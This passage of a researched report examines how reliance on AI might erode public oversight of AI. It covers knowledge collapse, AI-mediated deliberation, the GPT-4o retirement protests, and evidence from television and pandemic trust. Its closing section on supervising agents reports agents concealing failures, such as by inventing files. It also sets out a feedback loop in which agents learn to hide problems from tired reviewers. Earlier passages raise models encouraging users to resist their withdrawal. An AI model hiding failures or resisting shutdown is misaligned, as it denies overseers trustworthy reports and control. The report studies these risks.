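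When people respond strongly enough for collapse to be possible, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a certain accuracy threshold, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. The amount it needs rises as the AI becomes more accurate, and above the threshold, knowledge collapses from any starting point. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though it gives each of them better advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and they raise the threshold.

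The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Few governments would agree to make medical advice less accurate to encourage people to study. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls this remedy politically infeasible and favors better ways of collecting and checking human knowledge.

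The same critique identifies two larger weaknesses. Collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. The main model also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins. They relax this assumption in an extension, where some knowledge remains in the collapsed state because AI produces it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that overlap would change its conclusions about stability. Grandparents, teachers and senior colleagues pass on a great deal of knowledge that younger people made no effort to discover.

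Some evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects for which ChatGPT was a good substitute. But a drop in posts doesn't necessarily mean a loss of knowledge, because the missing questions may have been routine ones that earlier answers covered.

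The shared knowledge that matters most for oversight may be knowledge of how AI systems fail. When engineers discuss a strange failure in public, regulators and other engineers have a chance to recognize the pattern. If each engineer instead asks an AI for a fix in private, the same failure could occur in a hundred companies before anyone connects the cases. Private fixes could also prevent some accidents, so the net effect is uncertain.

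### AI that helps people talk to one another

AI can also help groups deliberate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should do so on a large scale. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue together and make recommendations, often work well but usually have only 50 to 200 members. Anyone can comment on a proposed regulation, but most commenters never respond to one another, and officials struggle to learn much from thousands of overlapping comments. AI can translate, summarize and sort contributions at a far lower cost than human facilitators.

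Tessler and colleagues (2024) used AI to help groups find common ground. In another experiment, an AI suggested more considerate wording to people on opposite sides of a political dispute, which improved their understanding of one another without changing their views on policy. Enríquez found that people took less extreme positions after an AI asked them to explain their reasons, even though it supplied no information. They seemed to moderate because they had considered other people's perspectives, not because they had found better arguments.

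AI can also correct mistaken beliefs about what other people want. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties. Such charts could help a society stop using a faulty AI system if most people are willing to stop but wrongly expect others to refuse.

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish an AI that discovers agreement, by finding statements that people on different sides have already written or endorsed, from one that generates agreement by writing a compromise itself. The second kind may take over the reasoning that makes an agreement worth having. In terms of the jury theorem, a good mediator gives each person access to what the others know, whereas a shared adviser gives everyone the same advice. Both may produce agreement, so the amount of agreement is a poor measure of whether the AI has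 helped.

An AI summary of 10,000 comments always leaves something out, and anyone who reads only the summary relies on the AI's choice of what to include. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the comments. Suppose a government consults the public on an AI system used in hospitals. Most comments are favorable, but two nurses report that the system sometimes suppresses alarms. A summary could accurately report that most people are satisfied and still omit the nurses' comments, which are the most important ones. Warnings about new dangers often come from only a few people at first, so a tool that helps a society find common ground could also make it slower to notice those dangers.

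Enríquez and colleagues list other risks, including biased training, sycophancy, and citizens letting AI form their opinions. Their concern about sycophancy rests partly on an experiment in which chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme by agreeing with them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, that experiment found no such effect from standard models, and only sometimes found it from models deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable. The risk therefore depends on the model, and a platform could test for it before letting the public use the model.

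Enríquez and colleagues recommend that an AI get people's approval for anything it writes on their behalf, offer them several options instead of one, and remain optional to use. They also want to keep AI at a distance from formal decisions. They acknowledge that research has shown parts of such a system working in carefully designed settings, but has not shown the system working reliably in general use. A platform built for deliberation can follow these rules because its purpose is to get people to talk to one another. A general assistant doesn't have that purpose, and someone who asks it what to think about a new AI law can get a clear, balanced answer without hearing from anyone the law would affect.

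## When attachment to a model makes it harder to withdraw

Reliance on AI could also weaken oversight without changing how people judge or deliberate. If an AI system turns out to be dangerous, the last resort is to alter it or switch it off, and people attached to it may fight that decision. This could happen without most of the other steps in the chain. It requires only enough attached users and a decision-maker who gives in to them.

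The best-documented case is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that some ChatGPT users came to regard as a friend or partner.

### How GPT-4o came back, and then went

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some Reddit users complained of broken workflows, while others felt they had lost someone. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

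OpenAI gave way within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return, as Roth (2025) reported in *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it*. On 12 August he made it a standard option for all paying subscribers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He told Platformer that the company had not considered these bonds, but that few users had intense ones.

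A second dispute began in September, when ChatGPT started switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September. Users noticed the switches and petitioned against them. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching and described it as a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it.

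On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that free users could not choose it at all. If only 5% of users had the option, for example, that 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

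OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. Business customers kept some access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still build on the model until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The campaign continued too. In *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition by October 2026. It also described a vigil outside OpenAI's offices, where about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes.

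### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the protest hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers classified every post. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6.3% expressed both. Roughly two-thirds expressed neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a small, vocal group.

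Lai also searched the posts for words about losing a choice. Of the posts that contained them, 27.7% also talked about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts with these words were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai suggests that being forced to switch turned private complaints into a public campaign. The pattern fits that explanation but can't prove it, because people who already thought in terms of rights may have been more likely to mention choice.

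Attachment may also explain why people protested instead of leaving. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users rebuilt their companions on other services. Many of GPT-4o's defenders believed their companions could exist only on that model, and one wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People who think a companion can't move can only press the company to keep the model available. Not all users believed this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that by February 2026 some users were building their own versions.

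Wu's much larger study used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| The way it talked and answered | 30.6% |
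| Users' rights, choice or fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help with work and other tasks, or shared history | 11.4% |

*Wu's classification of 22,879 posts. Each post could count under two reasons.*

Relationships were the most common reason, but only 36.7% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned a relationship. That is about 15% of all the posts Wu could interpret. The 36.7% isn't comparable with Lai's 27%, which is a share of all posts.

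Users' demands were also mixed. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In 21% they objected to changes in how it behaved, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used.

These figures are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, by comparing one human reader's labels with those of a panel of AI models on 200 posts. They agreed moderately well. The average account posted about ten times, so the most persistent campaigners count for more.

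### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model of the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with users who were lonely, grieving, suicidal or otherwise struggling. Each model completed every conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

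| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but more willing to give advice best left to professionals. In a conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the danger fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman consider this result the most critical for safety.

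The study doesn't show that users imagined the change. Its empathy scores are close to the top of the scale, leaving little room for a difference to appear. The AI judge belongs to Michael Keeman's own company, and no human rated the replies. The study also didn't test the full-size GPT-5 models that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. People may also have missed GPT-4o's humor or informality, which a clinical measure of empathy could overlook. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's style and said it had adjusted later models in response.

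But the results do suggest that affection for a model is a poor guide to its safety. Most users never discuss self-harm with a chatbot, so they can't know how it would respond. Attached users who campaign to keep a model can reliably describe what it does for them, but their testimony is weak evidence about its rare failures.

### What users stood to lose

Many of the objections were reasonable. One person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a creative partner in a business and lost it without notice. Others had spent months learning how to get good work from it. 量子位, citing Forbes, reports that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

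Sudden changes had distressed users before. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users compared it to a death. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose after only four weeks of short daily chats. Neither Lai nor Wu measured users' health, so the evidence that losing GPT-4o harmed people is mostly users' own testimony.

A company can reduce this harm fairly cheaply. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Wu recommends reasonable notice and disclosure of major changes while a model is still in use. OpenAI's practice seems to have improved since. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3.

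Attached users can also contribute to oversight because they have a strong reason to watch a model closely. They noticed when ChatGPT switched models mid-conversation, and Wu argues that users know things about a model's everyday behavior that a company's tests miss.

### What the pressure achieved

The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days, but attachment was only part of the reason. GPT-5's launch had also gone badly, with a faulty system for choosing between models that annoyed even people who had no bond with GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* points out that this left many vulnerable users without it. If concern for attached users had been the main motive, OpenAI would probably have restored it for everyone, so lost revenue may have mattered more.

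After August, the pressure no longer changed OpenAI's decisions. The company kept its safety measure in September despite the petition, and it retired the model in February even though posts under the hashtag had reached their highest level. By then users had received some warning, most had moved to newer models, and OpenAI could offer them a warmer replacement. The number of angry posts therefore seems to have mattered less than the number of customers affected and the alternatives they had.

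People disagree about whether GPT-4o was dangerous. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents the retirement as a response to those harms, but OpenAI's announcement did not cite the lawsuits or safety as a reason. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. If the plaintiffs are right, the protest prolonged access to a harmful product by six months. The case is only indirect evidence about how attachment would affect a decision to stop a system that threatened society as a whole, because OpenAI was not making such a decision.

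### How an emergency would differ

In an emergency, the danger itself would carry more weight. Suppose that an official or executive withdraws a system only if

*p* × *H* > *C* + *A*

where *p* is the chance that the system causes a disaster, *H* is the harm the decision-maker takes into account, *C* is the ordinary cost of losing the service, and *A* is the added cost of opposition from attached users. With invented values of *H* = 1,000, *C* = 10 and *A* = 5, they act once *p* exceeds 1.5%. Without the opposition, they would act at 1%. If the danger were obvious, with *p* at 50%, attachment would make no difference. It would matter when the evidence was early and disputed, as warnings about a new technology often are.

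The threshold also depends on who decides. A company might count only the harm it expects to pay for. If that were a tenth of the total, *H* would be 100, and attachment would raise the threshold from 10% to 15%. OpenAI alone controlled GPT-4o, and some of the protesters were its customers. A regulator or court has no subscriptions to lose, although elected politicians would hear from the same users, in their role as voters.

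China offers a partial comparison. On 15 July 2026, at least two major platforms removed the AI companions that users had created, as the journalist 姜 (2026) reports in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*. New state rules that took effect the same day forbid services from encouraging emotional dependence or offering virtual partners to minors. Users complained publicly, tried to copy their companions into other programs, and in some cases sued. A month later, the platforms had not responded publicly. Companies may find it harder to reverse a decision that a government backs, but a month is too short to tell whether pressure from users will eventually work.

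An emergency would also leave little time for notice. Platformer's column argues that users deserve several months' warning before a company withdraws a model, but makes an exception for the risk of catastrophic harm. If a fault affected all of a company's models, the company could not offer a replacement either. Hospitals and businesses that depended on the system would then object too, and they might well have more influence than people who missed a companion.

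Removing a model from an app also doesn't switch it off. Developers can still use GPT-4o, for example. Some campaigners want OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group demanded this in July 2026, arguing that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. That may be a fair argument for this model, but nobody can recall published weights. If attached users persuaded a company to publish the weights of a dangerous model, they would make withdrawal impossible instead of delaying it.

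A model might also encourage its users to defend it. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport could lead people to oppose its removal. Lai and Wu analyzed public posts, not private conversations, so their studies can't show whether GPT-4o encouraged users to defend it.

### Protections for the AI itself

If attached users came to believe that an AI had interests, they might oppose its withdrawal for the AI's sake as well as their own. The evidence for this is thin. In Wu's study, 12% of the posts that made a demand concerned rights and welfare, but that category covers both users and AI. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm AI made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, but people can believe this without supporting protections for it.

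AI companies disagree about such protections. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, and it now interviews models before retiring them. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. If he is right, such policies could make the models themselves resist withdrawal. But keeping the weights also makes a shutdown reversible, so a company could act on weaker evidence and restore the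 model if the alarm proved false. Users might accept a reversible shutdown more readily than deletion. By July 2026 GPT-4o's defenders were asking, at minimum, for a promise not to delete it.

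## Whether weaker ties and judgment reach the institutions that oversee AI

Attached users can pressure a company directly, but weaker ties and poorer judgment affect oversight only if they change how legislators, regulators, courts, independent testers and companies do their work. This sixth step of the chain has the least direct evidence. No published study appears to compare how well AI regulators performed before and after the public came to rely on chatbots. The closest evidence concerns television, trust during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people who supervise AI at work.

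### What each overseer needs

| Overseer | From the public | From its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Attention, and votes that reward or punish | Time to study a bill, advice from people with no stake in it |
| Regulators | Complaints, reports of accidents, compliance with orders | Technical skill, independence from the companies |
| Courts | People willing to sue, testify and serve on juries | Time to weigh technical evidence |
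| Independent testers | Attention to what they find | Skill, and funding that doesn't depend on the result |
| AI companies | Customers who complain or leave | Engineers who check the system and report problems |

The number of people needed for oversight to work varies widely. A lawsuit can start with one plaintiff, and a regulator can open an investigation after a few dozen good complaints, even if everyone else is indifferent. An election takes a majority, although a few percent of voters can decide a close one. Some emergency orders fail unless almost everyone complies. A general decline in ties and judgment should therefore do little damage to complaints and lawsuits, but much more to mass compliance.

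However, withdrawing an AI system seldom requires many people to comply. OpenAI retired GPT-4o without its users' cooperation, and a government could stop a dangerous model by ordering one company to switch it off. The government would need help from millions of people only if they were running copies of the model themselves, or if the model had already caused something like an epidemic that people could contain only by changing their behavior. Lessons from the pandemic therefore apply to some AI emergencies but not to most decisions about AI.

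Staffing problems often have causes unrelated to how people use chatbots. For example, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, the European Union's AI Office must get much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates because they have most of the knowledge.

### Television and village roads in Java

Earlier media offer a test of whether a decline in social life makes government worse. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block some television signals, so villages in the same district can receive different numbers of channels. Villages with better and worse reception looked broadly similar before private television arrived, so later differences between them probably reflect the broadcasts.

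Each village was also building a road, one to three kilometers long, with money from a World Bank loan. Villagers planned the work at open meetings, where the builders later had to account for their spending. Olken's team attended the meetings and recorded how many people came and who spoke. Engineers then estimated each road's actual cost, and Olken treated the gap between that estimate and the official cost as missing money.

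| Outcome | Change with each extra television channel |
|---|---|
| Time spent on television and radio | 14 more minutes a day (8%) |
| Social groups in the village | 7% fewer |
| Types of group an adult took part in | 4% fewer |
| Adults who say people in general can be trusted | 3.6 points fewer, from an average of 25% |
| Attendance at road meetings | 3% lower |
| Number of people who spoke at meetings | No detectable change |
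| Chance that a meeting discussed corruption | No detectable change |
| Missing money, as a share of the road's cost | 3.3 points less, from an average of about 24% |

*Results from Olken. Radio is included because villages with good television reception also tend to have good radio reception.*

The effects on social life were fairly large for a single extra channel. They also appeared in a second test, which followed rural areas across Indonesia before and after private television arrived in 1993. In that test, each extra channel reduced the share of people who took part in any social group over three months by 2.4 percentage points.

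Yet the road projects showed at most a very small increase in corruption. For each extra channel, the margin of error on Olken's estimate runs from about 7 points less missing money to 0.4 points more. The apparent decrease in missing money may be chance, because it lost statistical significance when Olken changed which villages to include.

One possible explanation is that the people who stopped coming to meetings had contributed little to them. In an earlier experiment in the same villages, Olken sent extra meeting invitations, and the added participation had no significant effect on missing money either, so public attendance may not have been what kept the builders honest. Olken also warns that television could have affected village government in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of weaker social ties.

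A few attentive villagers may be enough to oversee the building of a road, because anyone can walk along it and see whether the builders used enough gravel. Few people can inspect an AI system, so public ignorance might matter more for AI. But oversight of AI also depends more on professionals and less on who attends meetings, so a decline in attendance might matter less. The study is best read as a warning against assuming that institutions decline whenever social life does.

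### Berlusconi's channels

In Italy, television did have lasting political effects. Mediaset, the commercial network owned by Silvio Berlusconi, reached about half of the population by 1985 and nearly everyone by 1990. Until 1991 it showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and light entertainment, but no news. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) obtained the locations of all 1,710 of the network's transmitters in 1985 and compared otherwise similar municipalities whose reception differed because of the terrain.

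A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points when he first ran for office in 1994. The effect was between 0.7 and 1.0 points in each of the next four elections, through 2008. It disappeared in 2013, but the Five Star Movement, another populist party led by an entertainer, gained 0.5 points more in places with the stronger signal. The final version of the study (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019, *American Economic Review*) reports the same lasting effect on Berlusconi's vote.

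Among people who were under 10 in 1985, a stronger signal raised the chance of later voting for Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, by 7.8 percentage points. Among those 55 or older, it raised the chance by 9.8 points, and it had no significant effect on the ages in between. As adults, the children with a stronger signal scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, though the literacy result is only weakly distinguishable from chance. They were also 13 points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association.

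The older viewers kept watching the channels they had come to like. After Mediaset introduced news in 1991, they were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news there, and that news favored Berlusconi. They had become attached to a source that had nothing to do with politics and later got political information from it, as might happen with an AI companion. This shows only that attached viewers saw more of the news, not that attachment made it more convincing.

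The votes also affected who oversaw television. According to Durante and colleagues, Berlusconi ran for office partly because he feared a victory by the left, which objected to Mediaset's dominance and wanted to reform the media industry. Early viewers therefore helped elect the owner of the network that reformers wanted to restrain. A company whose chatbot had millions of devoted users might gain a similar advantage without telling them how to vote.

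But the most damaging failure of oversight came earlier and had little to do with viewers' judgment. In 1984 prosecutors in Turin and Rome cited a Constitutional Court ruling and demanded that Mediaset's transmitters be disconnected. The government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's longtime political sponsor, legalized the broadcasts by emergency decree. The study also measures votes, not the quality of Italian regulators or courts, and voting for a populist party is not in itself a failure of oversight.

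How much the childhood effect applies to AI depends on how children use it. Durante and colleagues suggest that entertainment crowded out reading and other demanding activities, and they cite evidence that educational programs improve children's skills. A chatbot that writes a child's essays might likewise crowd out demanding work, while one that explains fractions might improve the child's skills. There was no measurable effect on people aged 10 to 54, which is a reason to doubt that AI would quickly change the political judgment of most working adults.

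### Whether trust improves government

Research on how voters treat politicians who misbehave supports the chain more directly. *Social Capital and Political Accountability* (Nannicini, Stella and colleagues, 2012) compared Italian electoral districts, using blood donations per person to measure how willing people were to help strangers. Before 1994, members of parliament whom prosecutors asked to investigate lost about 9% of their personal votes in districts with above-average donations and none elsewhere. After 1994, a one-standard-deviation increase in absence from parliament reduced a member's chance of re-election by about 12 percentage points in the high-donation districts and slightly increased it in the others.

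Their explanation is that selfish voters are easier to divide. Suppose a country has *N* regions, and a share *s* of voters in each judges politicians by the good of the whole country. The others care only about what their own region gets. As long as *s* is below one half, a corrupt politician can ignore the public-spirited voters and win by satisfying the rest in

*N* / (2(1 − *s*))

regions. With 100 regions, that means 50 of them if nobody is public-spirited, but 83 if 40% are. Corruption then becomes harder to sustain because the politician has to please more people. Once *s* passes one half, no politician can win without the public-spirited voters.

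The same logic could apply to AI. A company might offer jobs in one district and free services in another, and voters who cared only about their own gains would overlook a hidden fault. However, the differences between Italian districts have old local roots. Nannicini and colleagues allowed for income, education and newspaper readership, but their results provide little evidence on whether a few years of talking to chatbots could turn one kind of district into the other.

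The pandemic tested whether societies could act together in an emergency. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. Higher trust predicted lower infection rates, while official preparedness ratings did not predict infection rates. If the relationship with trust were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

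Those are large numbers, but trusting countries differ from distrustful ones in many other ways, and the study could not explain most of the variation in infections. Rountree, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Association of COVID-19 outcomes with measures of institutional and interpersonal trust*, found a similar pattern in 61 countries, with about 1,200 more deaths per million people in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones. That study also compares whole countries, so it has the same weakness. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* avoids some of these differences by comparing American states, and also concludes that trust between people played an outsized role.

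Studies of individuals find much weaker relationships. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID 19 pandemic* (Devine and colleagues) combined 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations. Trust in political institutions had a correlation of 0.11 with following public health rules, 0.10 with getting or accepting a vaccine, and −0.23 with believing conspiracy theories. But it had no reliable relationship with how seriously people took the risk. If the same holds for AI, trust would help a society carry out a response more than it would help people notice the danger.

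Trust also depends on how governments behave. Lab Manager describes a study by Haim, Ravanilla and Sexton of 800 villages in conflict areas of the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned 200 of them to a six-month program of regular contact with the government. Afterward, people in those villages cooperated more with a COVID-19 task force. This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than any comparison of countries. It shows that reliable officials can earn cooperation and suggests that governments can rebuild it fairly quickly, but it does not show that losing friends makes people uncooperative.

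OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that 42% of people across its member countries think their government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. Only 39% think that a policy would change if most people opposed it, but that share rose by 3 points between 2023 and 2025 in the 17 countries with comparable data. Chatbots spread rapidly over the same period, so there is no sign that they caused a sudden loss of trust in government. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* describes a longer decline in political trust that began well before chatbots.

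### When distrust helps

Oversight also needs distrust. Testers, auditors and journalists exist because people don't take a company's word for its own safety. A public that trusted every institution would have no reason to demand inspections, and trusting the wrong leader can make a crisis worse. Devine and colleagues found that people in the United States who trusted President Trump tended to comply less with public health measures, while those who trusted other institutions generally complied more. If a government wrongly assured people that an AI system was safe, those who trusted the government most would be the least likely to object.

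The objection is correct, but the chain is about a different kind of trust, citizens' trust in one another. In 1958 the political scientist Edward Banfield described a society in which people cooperate only with their families and "checking on officials will be the business of other officials only." Citizens who trust one another find it easier to organize against someone they all distrust. A study of Italian towns by Redoano, Bracco and colleagues (2021) even suggests that people can trust politicians and still judge them strictly. Towns with more trust in politicians had better-performing mayors but also replaced them more often.

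Oversight would suffer most if people distrusted one another and trusted AI too much. Loneliness and flattery might push people that way, but nobody has measured both kinds of trust in the same users over time. General cynicism would not help either, because a person who thinks all experts lie has no reason to believe an expert who reports a real fault.

### People who supervise AI agents

Effects on the public reach overseers through elections, complaints or compliance, but AI can affect overseers much more directly if they rely on it themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

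An AI agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. Most requests are harmless, so people start approving them without looking closely. The agent also does the work that used to keep its supervisor in practice. When a rare and serious failure comes, the supervisor has lost track of what the agent is doing and may no longer have the skill to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which better machines leave operators less prepared for the failures they still have to handle.

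The paper contains no new data, and its evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. They also cite programmers' reports of losing concentration, and older studies in which operators of automated systems became less vigilant. These sources support the claim that people often supervise AI poorly.

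There is less support for the claim that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it over time. A programmer who skims an agent's work now may have skimmed colleagues' work before. Testing the claim would require following the same supervisors for months and measuring how many errors they caught. The two colonoscopy studies come closest to this, and only one found a decline. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues does not independently confirm the case for weaker judgment in general, because it relies on some of the same research, including the experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues.

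Their most worrying idea is a feedback loop, which they describe as "potential":

1. A tired supervisor approves plans that merely sound convincing.
2. The developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next version on it.
3. The new version learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Supervisors find even less reason to look closely.

As with training on users' thumbs-up ratings, this could happen without anyone at the company intending it. An agent might then learn which failures its supervisor tends to miss and hide problems there. In experiments, agents have already concealed failures, for example by inventing files, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that a deployed system has gone through the full loop. When Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, it neither favored nor penalized replies that took over a user's judgment,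 so training doesn't always encourage such replies.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- **Friction:** supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's, and explicitly verify any step with serious consequences.
- **Better decisions to make:** the agent works freely within set limits and asks only about choices that need human judgment.
- **Monitoring of supervisors:** the employer plants known errors and watches whether people catch them.
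- **Practice:** supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Rest:** they take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design:** nobody who gains from an approval is responsible for giving it.

Planted errors are especially useful because they give an estimate of how many real errors a supervisor misses. A supervisor who catches 40 out of 100 planted errors probably misses about 60% of similar real ones. An employer could also use the results to judge productivity, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. People may also dislike tools that slow them down.

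The remedies draw on research in other settings, and nobody has tested the full set with AI agents. But employers can provide the bonuses and immediate feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, so poor supervision may be easier to correct at work than among voters.

### Officials who ask AI for advice

The evidence on legislators and civil servants who take advice from AI is much thinner than the evidence on programmers and doctors, and the case for concern is mostly an analogy. The World Economic Forum article cites flight simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% in some scenarios, even though the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. The article also argues that people who review AI's work instead of doing it themselves lose the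 skill to check it, and gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. Its separate point about elected bodies is that the technical reality of AI systems is hard to put into terms they can debate.

Officials may have months to consider a bill, whereas a pilot has seconds to respond, and opposing parties, lobbyists and courts all have reasons to look for errors in it. But officials may never learn that a rule failed, while a pilot finds out quickly when something goes wrong. Officials in many offices may also ask the same assistant to summarize the same proposal, and all of them could miss a loophole that the summary left out. Opposing parties would be less likely to catch it if they had used that assistant too.

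AI also gives overseers more time, which many of them lack. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 accident reports a month and has staff to read 100 of them, chosen at random. If the staff recognize 90% of the serious cases they read, they catch 9% of all serious cases. Then an AI starts screening every report and flags 70% of the serious ones, while the staff become less careful and recognize only 80% of those. The regulator now catches 56% of all serious cases, so it oversees the industry far better even though its staff have lost some skill.

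But if the screening AI never flagged a certain fault, perhaps because it had the same fault itself, the regulator would catch none of those cases, whereas reading at random would have caught 9%. Continuing to read a random sample by hand would guard against this and keep the staff in practice. The effect of AI on officials therefore depends far more on how their agency uses it than on whether any of them feel attached to a chatbot.

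### How effects shrink along the chain

Even if every link between private life and oversight is real, the combined effect may be tiny. Suppose that reliance on AI weakens people's ties by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. Suppose also that each standard deviation of weaker ties reduces useful public behavior, such as complaining, voting on the issue and complying, by 0.2, and that each standard deviation of that behavior changes an institution's performance by 0.2. The total effect is

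0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 standard deviations

An institution of average quality would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 49.8th. The middle figure is also a high estimate, since Devine and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 between political trust and compliance, and some of that association may not be causal.

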